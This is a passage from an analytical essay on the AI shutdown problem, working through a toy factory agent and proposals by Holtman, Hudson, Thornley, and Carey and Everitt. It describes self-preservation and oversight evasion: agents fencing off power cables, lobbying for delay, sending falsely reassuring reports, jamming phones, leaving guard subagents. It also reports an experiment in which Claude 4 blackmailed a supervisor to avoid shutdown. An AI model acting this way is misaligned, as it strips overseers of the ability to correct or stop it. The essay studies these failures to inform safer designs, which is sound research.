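In the real factory the upload works, so nobody attacks. But the upload starts the countdown to the imagined attack, and this can give the agent a reason to put it off. The agent can lobby people to wait, at a cost of one car out of the ten it could make in that step. Holtman varied its lobbying power, measured by how many steps of delay each round of lobbying achieved:

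- At 0.3 and below, the agent didn't lobby, and people uploaded the new goal after the sixth step as usual.
- From 0.4 to 0.8, it lobbied, and people uploaded the new goal later than they otherwise would have.
- At 1 and above, it didn't lobby before the upload.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the more powerful agents stopped lobbying. They probably stopped because a persuasive agent can hold off the imagined attack after the imagined upload, so it has less need to delay the real attack. An agent can do this only with defences that can wait until after the upload. If its best defence were a fence that took several steps to build, the agent might have to start building a real one before the upload.

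The simulation also casts doubt on one way to discourage the agent from starting fights, which is to edit the imagined world so that people there have powerful weapons or allies. Holtman suggests this for several designs, but warns that it might make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous, because better-armed people could do more damage in the attack that the agent is trying to avoid.

### Agents that expect contented people

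The compensated agent from 2015 has no need for the fence. It conditions on nobody pressing the button, so it plans as if people are content and therefore won't cut the power.

- No fence: 100
- Fence: 95

With the fence up, the cases where nobody presses the button include some where people are alarmed, but the fence also keeps those people from the cable, so the output is still 100 before the cost of the fence. The agent therefore saves 5 units by not building the fence, and people keep their access to the button.

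This depends on the button being fairly reliable. Suppose it fails for 5% of the alarmed people who try to press it. Then in every 100 cases, the button goes unpressed in 62: 60 where people are content and 2 where they are alarmed. Somebody cuts the power in 1.5 of these 62 cases, which lowers the average to about 97.6, and the fence still isn't worth building. If the button fails 20% of the time, people are alarmed in 8 of the 68 unpressed cases and somebody cuts the power in 6, so the average falls to about 91. The agent then builds the fence, as it would at any failure rate above about 11%.

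The compensated agent will also defend itself against anyone who wouldn't have used the button. If thieves steal the power cable in one run out of ten, whatever the mood in the factory, the agent expects 90 without a fence and 95 with one. It therefore builds a fence against thieves, which also keeps the manager from reaching the button.

The compensated agent can exploit the button because people's alarm is linked to whether they press it. The same link lets the agent infer that it has little to fear from people who haven't pressed. An agent that intervenes cuts the link, so it has to plan for a factory full of alarmed people whose button doesn't work.

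### From the fence to tools, phones and rivals

Suppose people could attack the power cable, stop fuel deliveries, jam the factory's network or bomb the building. If the agent protects only the cable, alarmed people will choose another method, and the chance of interference stays at 0.3. Protecting all four targets for 5 units each leaves the agent with 80, which is still better than 70.

But all four attacks require people to organise. Suppose they do this by phone. Jamming every phone in the district takes 8 units from the agent and leaves it with 92, so it chooses this defence, which affects the most people, including many who have never heard of the factory. People also use those phones to talk to their families, ask about the change in the river's colour and call ambulances. The agent gives weight to these uses only if they matter to its normal goal.

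Most of what people need in order to interfere is useful for many other things:

- Tools. A digger can cut a cable or build a house.
- Movement. People have to be able to reach whatever they want to turn off.
- Information. They can't object to a leak that they don't know about.
- Institutions. A court can order a power company to disconnect a customer.
- Rival projects. Another company's AI could help people to shut down this one, or take over the resources it needs.

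Limiting any of these makes interference harder, so the agent has some reason to limit all of them. How far it goes depends on how much effort and resources each restriction takes and how much danger remains. Long jobs justify much more restriction than short ones. If the chance of serious interference is 3% a year, it is about 46% over twenty years, so a restriction that isn't worthwhile for the first year alone may be well worth imposing for all twenty.

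An undo button gives the agent more to defend. If people press it and nothing happens, they may dismantle the agent's work by hand. An agent that plans under do(no press) then has reason to protect everything it has built, for as long as that work counts toward its goal.

Holtman's penalty for letting objects into the safety zone around the agent's hardware can have similar effects. He warns that a very large penalty would lead the agent to divert resources to "all kinds of defenses around the safety zones", which might endanger bystanders.

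Manipulation, Taylor's own example, leaves people free to reach the button but makes them much less likely to see a reason to press it. Suppose the agent can send reassuring reports for 1 unit, and that these reduce the chance of alarm from 0.4 to 0.02. The chance of a power cut then falls to 0.015, so the plan is worth 98.5 − 1 = 97.5, more than any fence in the table.

Threats can also keep people from the button. Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. It could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The experiment doesn't test Taylor's argument, because nobody had designed the model to ignore a button, but it does show that a model with no physical powers can put pressure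 on the person who can shut it down.

### When a defence isn't worth building

With the numbers used so far, the fence is worth building only if the chance of a power cut is above 5%. Several things could lower the chance below 5% or make the fence a bad choice for another reason.

People may pose little threat. If fewer than one in eight of those alarmed would cut the power, the agent leaves the site open. Defences may also be expensive. A fence that costs more than 30 isn't worth having even against the original threat, and the agent could lose more in a long siege than it would gain from the job.

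The agent may need people's help. Suppose workers contribute 40 of the factory's 100 units. A plain fence would shut them out and leave the agent with 100 − 40 − 5 = 55, so it would do better with no fence. But a fence with a guarded staff entrance would use 12 units and leave the agent with 88. The guard could admit workers who seemed content and turn away those who seemed worried. The agent's dependence on people therefore best protects their access to the button when it can't tell worried workers from content ones, and this protection lasts only until machines can do the same work.

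Short jobs leave little time for interference. If the job takes an hour and people would need a day to arrange a power cut, the agent can ignore them.

At the other extreme, an agent may be so secure against other interference that it gains nothing from building more defences. People may then still be able to reach the button, but it is their only means of control. If the agent is secure because it has already built defences, those defences may have cut people off from the button.

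Thorstad suggests that the agent might instead learn from people's alarm. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that takes this into account may prefer to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once told to.

In the fence example, whether the agent builds the fence depends on the value, v, that it assigns to a run people object to strongly enough to cut the power. The fence saves such a run 30% of the time, so it is worth building only if 0.3 × v is more than 5, which means v must be above about 17. An agent that thought such a run was probably worthless would leave the cable unguarded, and one that thought the run was harmful would have reason to help people find the cable.

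The factory agent can't reason like this, because its goal counts only output, and frightening people doesn't make a car or a paperclip count for less. Thorstad would reply that someone has to show that real agents will care so little about what people want. But people want a button mainly in case the agent's goal is wrong, and a wrong goal may give no weight to their alarm.

### Promises, sealed rooms and short runs

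The simplest reply to Taylor's problem is for people to promise not to try anything else if the button fails. The agent would then have nothing to defend against. Taylor mentions this idea but calls it brittle and unrealistic.

The agent has to believe that people would keep their promise not to interfere even when the button has failed and they are watching the agent do something alarming. For the fence not to be worth building, the chance that alarmed people would cut the power has to fall from three quarters to less than one eighth. If twenty people could each reach the cable, and each decided independently, each would have to be about 99.3% certain to keep the promise. The promise also doesn't bind strangers, who may notice that something is wrong and cut the power themselves.

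A promise that people really would keep would leave them without alternatives if the button failed for an ordinary reason, such as the corroded contact that the agent has no reason to replace. Holtman instead recommends that any powerful agent have several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, so that they are unlikely to fail together.

The designer of the probabilistic off-switch suggested an arrangement that doesn't depend on promises, while admitting that it wasn't a great solution:

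1. A willing overseer goes into a sealed control room that contains the button.
2. Only then does somebody start the agent, which runs for a few minutes or hours.
3. Monitors show the overseer what the agent is doing in its laboratory. The overseer can't leave the room or contact anyone until the run is over.
4. Nobody outside the room can see what the agent is doing.

If the button fails, the only person who knows enough to be alarmed can't do anything about it, and everyone else could cut the power but has no reason to. The agent therefore expects almost no interference and has nothing to gain from putting up a fence or hiding its actions.

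The drawback is that the designers impose many of the restrictions themselves. They cut one person off from everyone else and keep everyone else uninformed, which is roughly what an agent worried about interference would try to do. The overseer has to decide whether something on the monitors is dangerous without being able to ask an expert. The arrangement also suits only work whose effects stay inside the laboratory. If the agent sends emails, trades shares or releases smoke, people outside will find out, and they still have access to the power supply.

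When the overseer leaves the sealed room and describes what happened, people may decide to destroy whatever the agent has made. The room therefore removes the agent's motive to defend those things only if its goal gives them no value after the run ends.

The same designer proposed changing the agent's goal so that it wants to finish a task and then terminate itself as soon as possible. The agent shouldn't accept a delay of even one time step to remove a tiny risk that somebody will stop it. Building a fence takes time, so an agent in enough of a hurry won't build one.

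This works for tiny risks, but the risk in the factory is 30%. Suppose the fence delays the job by one step, and each step of delay lowers the score by 10. Building the fence now lowers the score by 15 in total, to 85, which is still better than the expected 70 without it. The agent gives up on the fence only when the chance of a power cut drops below 15%. A short run may reduce the chance that far, because people have less time to notice anything and organise a response, but they also have less time to notice that they ought to press the button.

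A participant in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* thought that a timer was probably a simpler way to get something like a shutdown button, since it avoids most of what makes the problem confusing. It doesn't avoid the effects of other people and machines around the agent, and it helps little with other kinds of correction. A timer stops the agent at a time chosen in advance, so people who become alarmed before then still need another way to stop it.

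An agent's defences can outlast it if it leaves a subagent behind, as Armstrong pointed out about the probabilistic off-switch. An agent with a ten-minute run and a goal that depends on output over the next ten years could use its last minute to start a machine that guards the factory. The agent would stop on time, but its button would then control nothing, and people would have no button for the machine.

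## Widening what the agent ignores, from the button to every interruption

The factory agent builds its fence because it expects alarmed people to cut the power after the button has failed. Designers could have it ignore the power cut too, by adding the assumption do(power stays on). A fence against power cuts would then lower its score by 5 and gain it nothing.

But in the cases the agent plans for, alarmed people now push a button and then pull a cable, neither of which does anything, and they are still alarmed. Suppose half of them would then turn back the fuel lorries, which also reduces the output to 0. That again gives the agent a reason to fence the site. If the designers add the lorries to the list of interruptions the agent ignores, a quarter of the alarmed people might smash the machines instead.

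| What the agent assumes people can't do | What alarmed people do next | Chance | No fence | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | Cut the power | 0.3 | 70 | 95 |
| Press the button or cut the power | Stop the fuel | 0.2 | 80 | 95 |
| Press the button, cut the power or stop the fuel | Smash the machines | 0.1 | 90 | 95 |

The agent leaves the site open only once the remaining danger falls below 5%. Until then, each time the designers add to the list, the threat comes from something else they haven't thought of yet.

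Each addition also has side effects. An agent that plans under do(power stays on) has no reason to pay its electricity bill. If the bill is 8 units, the agent expects to save 8 by not paying, but the company then disconnects it. Designers could narrow the assumption to "nobody cuts the power in order to stop the agent", but then they would have to define a motive. An electricity company might disconnect a factory to collect a debt, obey a court or stop a dangerous machine, or for all three reasons at once.

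### Ignoring everything people might do

The designers could have the agent ignore people's reactions altogether, instead of listing the interruptions it should ignore. It would plan as if people would behave the same way whatever it did. Such an agent would have no reason to keep anyone out, because it would assume that nothing it did could turn anyone against it.

It also can't deal with people. Suppose workers contribute 40 of the factory's 100 units and their wages use up 10. Paying them leaves 90. The agent assumes they will turn up either way, so it stops paying them and expects 100. The workers go home, and it gets 60. For the same reason, it wouldn't order a delivery or warn a driver that a crane was moving.

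If the designers also cut the link between what people do and what caused them to do it, the agent can't learn from people either. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a tank is leaking. An undetected leak would lose 40 units, and checking the tank uses 3. Then a manager runs in shouting about the tank, which ought to raise the chance of a leak to 90%. An agent that treats the shout as set from outside doesn't count it as evidence of a leak, so it keeps the chance at 5%. It doesn't check the tank, because it expects to lose only 2 units by not checking, when the real expected loss is 36.

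People notice what the agent does and respond, which makes them both useful to it and able to disrupt its plans. In a workable design, the agent therefore has to ignore some responses and take the rest into account. Two proposals from 2025 try to do this with a general rule instead of a list of responses to ignore.

### An agent that could refuse for free

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, sets the boundary at "proper channels", the routes by which designers send the agent a new goal. Designers can define these channels as widely or as narrowly as they like. Shutdown counts as a change of goal, since the agent switches to the goal of shutting down immediately.

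The method turns an existing goal into one that accepts updates:

1. With every action, the agent can also choose to accept or refuse any update that arrives while it is acting. Refusing is free.
2. The designers, or a trained part of the agent, predict how well each action would serve the original goal in the long run if the agent refused updates.
3. The agent receives that predicted amount as its reward for the action, whether it accepts or refuses.
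4. It receives a small bonus, δ, if it chooses to accept.

Written as a formula, with Q for the long-run prediction:

R = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ, if the agent accepts

R = Q(action, refusing updates), if the agent refuses

The agent optimizes only for its reward in the present step. It still makes long-term investments, because that reward is a prediction about the long term.

In the original factory, people press the button 40% of the time and the agent can give up 2 units to cut the wire. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

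| Choice | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire, refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the wire, accept updates | 60 | 101 |
| Cut the wire, refuse updates | 98 | 98 |
| Cut the wire, accept updates | 98 | 99 |

Even the original goal gives the agent no reason to cut the wire once it can refuse updates without penalty. The bonus then removes its reason to refuse. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

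The design also avoids the improbability drive. The prediction assumes that people press the button and the agent refuses, so the agent can't remove a breakdown from the average by arranging for someone to press the button afterwards.

Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal accepts updates and, until an update arrives, performs as well as it would with the original goal. The proof requires the original goal to be "basic", meaning that it places no value on preserving itself for its own sake. The performance claim also assumes that the rest of the world behaves the same way whichever goal the agent has. Hudson expects real people to cooperate more readily with an agent that accepts updates, which would help an agent with the new goal.

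A footnote adds that disrupting the channel must use up resources. If cutting the wire saved 1 unit of electricity, the agent would cut it and then accept any update that still got through. Holtman's agent could disable its button to gain a tenth of a car for the same reason. Hudson's definition would still count the goal as corrigible, since it requires only that the agent act the same way it would if updates couldn't change its goal.

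Hudson extends the power to refuse updates to cover successor agents. An update to any machine takes effect only if that machine and all its predecessors accept it. The first agent can then protect its successors from updates at no loss to itself, so it doesn't need to build successors that resist updates. It may still find resistant machines easier to build, so Hudson adds a penalty for building them. That requires a definition of which actions create such machines, and the larger the penalty, the more the agent gains from finding a way to build them that the definition technically doesn't cover.

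### Shutdown tiles and unripe fruit

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each tile has a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile sends a proper shutdown command, which the agent can refuse, and the other sends an improper one, which it can't. The agent can disable either tile by going to a button first.

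Hudson compared the transformed goal with four alternatives: ordinary training, a small reward for accepting a proper shutdown, a large reward for doing so, and an agent that could not refuse. Each agent practised on 512 episodes and then trained on 1,024 more, and Hudson repeated this 64 times.

With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted a proper shutdown in 57 of the 64 runs and reached the goal in the other 7. This is close to the maximum possible, because the tile doesn't always send its command. Each of the alternative agents accepted in fewer than 10% of runs. The agent that couldn't refuse went out of its way to disable the proper tile in 40 runs, and in 51 when the improper tile was already off. This supports the design's premise that an agent with an easy way to refuse won't look for a harder one.

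In the second world, the agent earns a point for every fruit it picks. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted this update in 95% to 98% of its tests, depending on how much fruit there was. The ordinary agent refused it about 95% of the time. The agent that couldn't refuse learned to stay away from supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked 0.33 supervised fruits per test, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agent. It also missed some of the ripe ones.

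### What people do after a refusal

Nothing further happens in either grid world when the agent refuses, but people in a factory would react. The agent's reward depends on a predicted future in which people push the button, the agent refuses, and they find it still running. Hudson's model records signals that arrive without causing an update, so the people in it could respond to them.

Suppose they respond as before, by cutting the power with probability 0.3, and a power cut isn't a proper channel. The prediction is then 70 without a fence and 95 with one. The bonus adds 1 to both, so the agent still builds the fence, even though it would accept an update from anyone who got past it.

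The first grid world shows the same tendency on a small scale. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the improper tile, and that tile didn't stop it in any of the 64 runs with both tiles active. This is the right behaviour if the tile stands for a hacker or a fault. But an agent that protects itself against improper interruptions will also protect itself against a frightened manager who tries to pull the cable instead of pressing the button.

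Marking the proper channel more reliably doesn't remove this problem. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent's work and lets the agent check the request's digital signature. The agent can then tell an authorised operator from somebody who has slipped a fake instruction into its files. This check should make it easier for the agent to obey the right requests and harder for outsiders to stop it, but it doesn't cover interruptions that have no signature, such as a power cut.

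Designers could also treat the power cut as a proper channel. They would then need to predict what would happen if the agent refused a power cut. It is much harder to let a program run without electricity than to let it ignore a message. If the agent learned from experience, as the grid-world agents did, it would need batteries that could keep it running. If it learned from a simulation instead, the simulated people would respond to the failed power cut by trying to stop the fuel deliveries.

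Hudson also leaves it to the agent's original goal to meet two of Carey and Everitt's requirements: that the agent keep people informed enough to know when to stop it, and that stopping it do no harm. The original goal could rule out the fence if it gives weight to people's access to the button, but not if it counts only output.

### Preferences between lives of equal length

Thornley's 2025 proposal is to make agents ignore how long they run instead. Training would give them preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent from start to shutdown.

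"Preference" here describes behaviour: an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. In Thornley's example, someone chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. The chips improve the mint, but the person still doesn't prefer it to pistachio. A POST agent likewise chooses at random between a long run and a short run, however much better either one becomes. An ordinary agent that valued the two equally would choose the long run as soon as that run offered one more paperclip.

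A capable agent in the real world won't see itself as choosing between resisting and allowing shutdown, a choice that would be disastrous to make at random. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, so each plan is a gamble over the same possible shutdown times. To cover such gambles, Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Similarly, if an ice cream shop picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer who doesn't mind which one comes up won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

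POST and this assumption, with a few others, lead to a rule called Neutrality. If one plan is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses it. (Thornley's earlier work called a similar rule Timestep Dominance.) In this example, an agent makes paperclips and people want to shut it down:

| Plan | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
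|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the plans separately for each length. Resisting uses a paperclip's worth of effort, so it yields one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. The neutral agent therefore allows shutdown, and would do so even if resisting were almost certain to delay it.

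Neutrality has nothing to say when one plan is better for a short run and the other for a long one. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later. To decide such cases, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe as a variant of expected utility maximisation with the probabilities of the lengths removed. The agent chooses plan X over plan Y if:

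sum over lengths of u(X | length) > sum over lengths of u(Y | length)

Taking the money now gives 1 for a short run and 1 for a long one, a total of 2. Investing gives 0 for a short run and 3 for a long one, a total of 3, so the agent invests. Designers can weight the utilities for each length, which makes the agent act as if early shutdown had a 1% or a 50% chance. The agent can't change these weights.

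Because these utilities are conditional on the length, Thornley's agent can still manage the news. In one of his examples, a late shutdown is worth 2.5 on average and an early shutdown is worth 2. The agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only after good news. More of the late shutdowns then follow good news, which raises their average to 3.33, while an early shutdown is still worth 2. But if building the robot lowers both values by 1, their sum falls from 4.5 to 3.33, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley relies on such schemes usually losing more utility than they gain, and on the agent choosing the version that loses the least, which people are likely to notice.

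### A power cut and an empty storeroom

Whether this agent builds a fence depends on what people would do to the agent. Suppose the factory makes 50 units in each half of a run, and building a fence reduces the total by 5. Without a fence, there is a 30% chance that somebody cuts the power at half-time and ends the agent's run. An ordinary agent expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 units without a fence and about 95 with one, so it builds the fence. Thornley's agent considers each run length separately. The fence lowers output from 50 to 45 in a short run and from 100 to 95 in a full run, so the agent leaves the site open.

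Now suppose people leave the power on but take away the raw materials at half-time. The run lasts just as long, but the agent makes nothing in the second half. If the chance of this is also 30%, a full-length run is worth 85 on average without a fence and 95 with one.

| Plan | Short run | Full run, if people would cut the power | Full run, if people would take the materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | 50 | 100 | 85 |
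| Fence | 45 | 95 | 95 |

The agent builds the fence to guard against losing its materials. If the weights are equal, its total is 140 with the fence and 135 without it. The fence's advantage grows if the designers give most of the weight to a full run so that the agent works properly on long jobs. The fence also keeps people from the button, but the agent gives that no weight because the button affects only the length of the run.

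Even the power cut may not count as shutdown, because Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. He has a good reason for this, which he illustrates with a rubbish-collecting robot that can either cross a road through traffic, with a 50% chance of being wrecked, or wait for a gap. If being wrecked counted as shutdown, crossing would change only the length of the robot's run, and it would have no reason to wait. Under the narrower definition, a wrecked robot counts as having a long run in which it achieves nothing. Crossing is then worth 2 and waiting 3, so the robot waits.

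If only the button's signal counts as a shutdown, a power cut is an injury, like being hit by a car, and the agent has a reason to fence off its power cable. To make the agent ignore power cuts, designers have to count any end to its run as a shutdown. But being hit by a car would then count too, so the agent may walk into traffic. They could make an exception for cables, but they would then have to start listing other exceptions.

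Thornley's best reply is that people who can shut the agent down won't bother to fight it in other ways. A commenter had described an agent that sends a drone to kill somebody in the way of a planned factory. The agent expects other people to shoot the drone down, so it prepares defences and hides them. The commenter worried that such defences might look much like resistance to shutdown. Thornley answered that hiding would help only if people who saw the drone would attack it and leave the agent running, which he thought implausible.

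The factory numbers support him if the button works and people use it first. Suppose 40 of every 100 runs alarm people, and they manage to press the button in 38 of those. That leaves 62 full runs, 2 of which involve alarmed people. If somebody takes the materials in three quarters of those 2, the chance of losing them in a full run is about 2.4% and the average loss is 1.2 units, so a fence isn't worth building for 5 units. The compensated agent had the same protection, because both agents infer from an unpressed button that people are probably content.

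It doesn't cover anyone who can't reach the button or has no interest in it. If thieves empty the storeroom halfway through one in five full runs, the average loss is 10, and the agent builds a fence that also keeps the manager out.

### Shutdown avoided by accident

Neutral agents can also block a shutdown button without trying. Thornley imagines an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Neutrality doesn't prevent this, because the agent gives up nothing to delay its shutdown. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

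That answer works well for a badly placed factory, but less well for a fence around the whole site, which blocks every button inside it. The spare buttons would have to be somewhere the agent had no other reason to enclose, and people would still need to know when to press them. Similarly, Thornley points out that a neutral agent won't use extra resources to hide what it is doing. But it might save a little effort by not sending reports, which would leave people uninformed even though the agent had hidden nothing.

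In another difficult case, the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. It might reason that if it resists and is still running later, it must be powerful and so could make 10 paperclips. Resisting then looks better if the agent is shut down late and worse if it is shut down early, and Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist as feebly as possible, raising its chance of a late shutdown from 10% to perhaps 10.01%.

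The opposite danger is recklessness, because an agent that doesn't defend itself against shutdown isn't deterred by it either. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Honest work leads to early shutdown 1% of the time, and theft 99% of the time. Theft gets the agent $1 more whether or not it is shut down early, so a neutral agent steals. On average it earns about $3, when it could have earned about $100 by working honestly.

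Hudson complains more broadly that such an agent's choices can depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases. Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless, but argues that people can shut down the agent that steals and retrain it to dislike stealing. This works only if people can recover from the damage and learn from it.

### Training agents not to pay for time

POST has one practical advantage over most of the designs discussed so far, which is that researchers have trained agents to satisfy it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced the method, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. The reward for a coin of value c in round i is:

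λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number below 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In round three, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as possible either way.

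Cullen and colleagues extended this from a single grid to 976 training grids and 200 new test grids, in which agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. On the new grids, agents trained with DReST chose fairly randomly between earlier and later shutdown. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for the shutdown time they had chosen, scoring 11% or 18% higher than ordinarily trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

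The most relevant results come from language models. *Towards shutdownable agents*, the later version of the study, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between runs of known length. It then tested them on 500 choices of a kind not included in the training. Each offered a way to make a longer run more likely, which raised the expected score but lowered the score for every particular length. An ordinary maximiser should therefore accept, and a neutral agent should refuse.

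| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The change is large and in the direction the theory predicts. But a neutral agent would never pay, and a model that answers according to these probabilities would still pay about a quarter of the time. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the influence was described more plainly, as influence over a human overseer. Training lowered the rate from 91%, but only to 47%.

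The researchers also checked whether the models had learned the intended rule or had just learned to avoid influencing shutdown. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score for each length, and was close to indifferent, as it should have been, when this made no difference to the score. Llama still tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length. This is probably the safer kind of mistake, but it means that Llama learned something simpler than Neutrality.

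All of these questions are about when the agent stops. An agent could pass every one and still build a fence around its materials.

### Whether the loss is worth it

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. His main example is the grid-world agent that presses the delay button only half the time. Its loss has no upper limit, since the game's designers can add any number of coins to the longer run.

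Thornley's agent wouldn't toss a coin like this in the real world, where every plan leaves both lengths possible, but it would still lose a lot of output. Suppose the factory needs a permit to stay open past half-time. Renewing it uses 1 unit and raises the chance of a full run from 10% to 90%. Average output would rise from 55 to 94, so the owners would want the agent to renew. But renewal lowers the score by 1 for both lengths, so the agent lets the permit lapse.

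Whether people should accept such losses depends on how likely agents are to resist dangerously if people don't accept them. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting such resistance is weaker than its supporters suppose. He asks whether the evidence shows that agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe would resist a request to stop. The shutdown tests on thirteen models involved one harmless task. When researchers told three of the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, the resistance disappeared, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models had a drive for self-preservation.

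He also questions the assumption in Thornley's earlier theorem that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its button, only what happens afterward. An agent that respected people's wishes would care, at least after they had asked it to stop.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns agents in situations they never met in training. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, many equally likely goals favour carrying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because modern models do generalise from their training. He compares it to supposing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one.

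This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it counts less against the proposal. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out neither to share people's goals nor to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The owners lose a permit needlessly if the agent has generalised well, but they can stop it if it has generalised badly, as long as it hasn't fenced off the button while guarding the storeroom.

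## Goals that include people's ability to act

The factory agent left people without a gate because its score did not include their access to the button. Designers could include it. Suppose the agent receives A points if anyone who decides to press the button can reach it, and the rest of the fence example stays the same.

| Plan | Value without the bonus | Value with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | 70 | 70 + A |
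| Plain fence | 95 | 95 |
| Fence with a gate, costing 6 | 94 | 94 + A |
| Same gate, but a few people slip through to the cable | 91 | 91 + A |

Before the access bonus A is added, the gate scores one point less than the plain fence, so the agent builds the gate for any A above 1. If a tenth of the people who would cut the power can get from the gate to the cable, A has to be above 4. The required bonus also grows with the value of the work. For a run worth 1,000 points, the leaky gate scores 31 points less than the plain fence before the bonus, so A has to be above 31. A fixed bonus for access can therefore be outweighed when the work is valuable enough, just as a fixed fine for blocking can.

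The agent can also reduce access without removing it. Suppose it can save half a unit by putting the gate on the far side of the site, where only 80% of alarmed people would arrive in time. If A = 2 and the bonus is proportional to the share who arrive, the near gate is worth 94 + 2 = 96 and the far gate 94.5 + 1.6 = 96.1. The agent therefore builds the far gate, as it would for any A below 2.5. To prevent this, A has to be large enough that the agent loses more bonus than it saves from any small reduction in access, including the most advantageous one, which designers are unlikely to have thought of.

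Reassuring reports are a harder problem. In the earlier example, they used up 1 unit, made alarm rare and were worth 97.5. People can still reach the button, so the bonus raises the reports' worth to 97.5 + A. This is more than the gate's 94 + A, however large A is.

Designers might respond by giving the agent the bonus, A, only when people are alarmed and can reach the button. The gate is then worth 94 + 0.4A and the reports 97.5 + 0.02A, so the agent prefers the gate if A is above about 9.2. But if the agent can also frighten everybody at a loss of 2 units, as in the original factory, the gate plus a fright is worth 92 + A, which is more than the gate alone once A is above about 3.3. So no size of bonus makes this agent build the gate without also influencing people's opinions.

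### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A better definition has to cover what people know and decide as well as where they can walk. Shutdown instructability, the condition that Carey and Everitt define, is meant to do this. In their model, the agent acts, a person asks for shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. Shutdown counts only if any subagents stop too. The model scores outcomes by the person's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

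1. It is obedient, meaning that P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. Because this is an intervention, the agent has to stop even in situations where the person would never in fact have asked.
2. It ensures that the person is vigilant. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect stopping to be better than carrying on. They are free to ask more often than that.
3. It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

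The third condition is needed because an agent can make shutting it down worse than letting it run. Suppose the factory agent takes over a town's heating and then overcharges for it. Letting it run is worth −5 to the townspeople, but shutting it down in winter is worth −50. Even though the townspeople are vigilant and the agent is obedient, nobody presses the button, because the town now depends on the agent for heat. A cautious agent would have kept the old boilers so that the town could shut it down and still have heat.

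From these conditions, Carey and Everitt prove that the person's expected utility is never negative. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always stopped, which the caution condition ensures is at least 0. This guarantee applies only on average, so a particular run can still go badly.

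The plain fence fails the definition, but which condition it breaks depends on what the designers count as a request. If only a press counts, alarmed people behind the fence can't make a request, so vigilance fails. If shouting "stop" at the fence also counts, people make the request and the agent ignores it, so obedience fails. False reassurance breaks vigilance when it keeps people from stopping something they would be better off without.

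### Doing what people need without being told

An agent could also shut down whenever the person's information favours stopping, whether or not they ask. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned. It would suit a factory that nobody watches at night. If it is also cautious, it guarantees the same average benefit.

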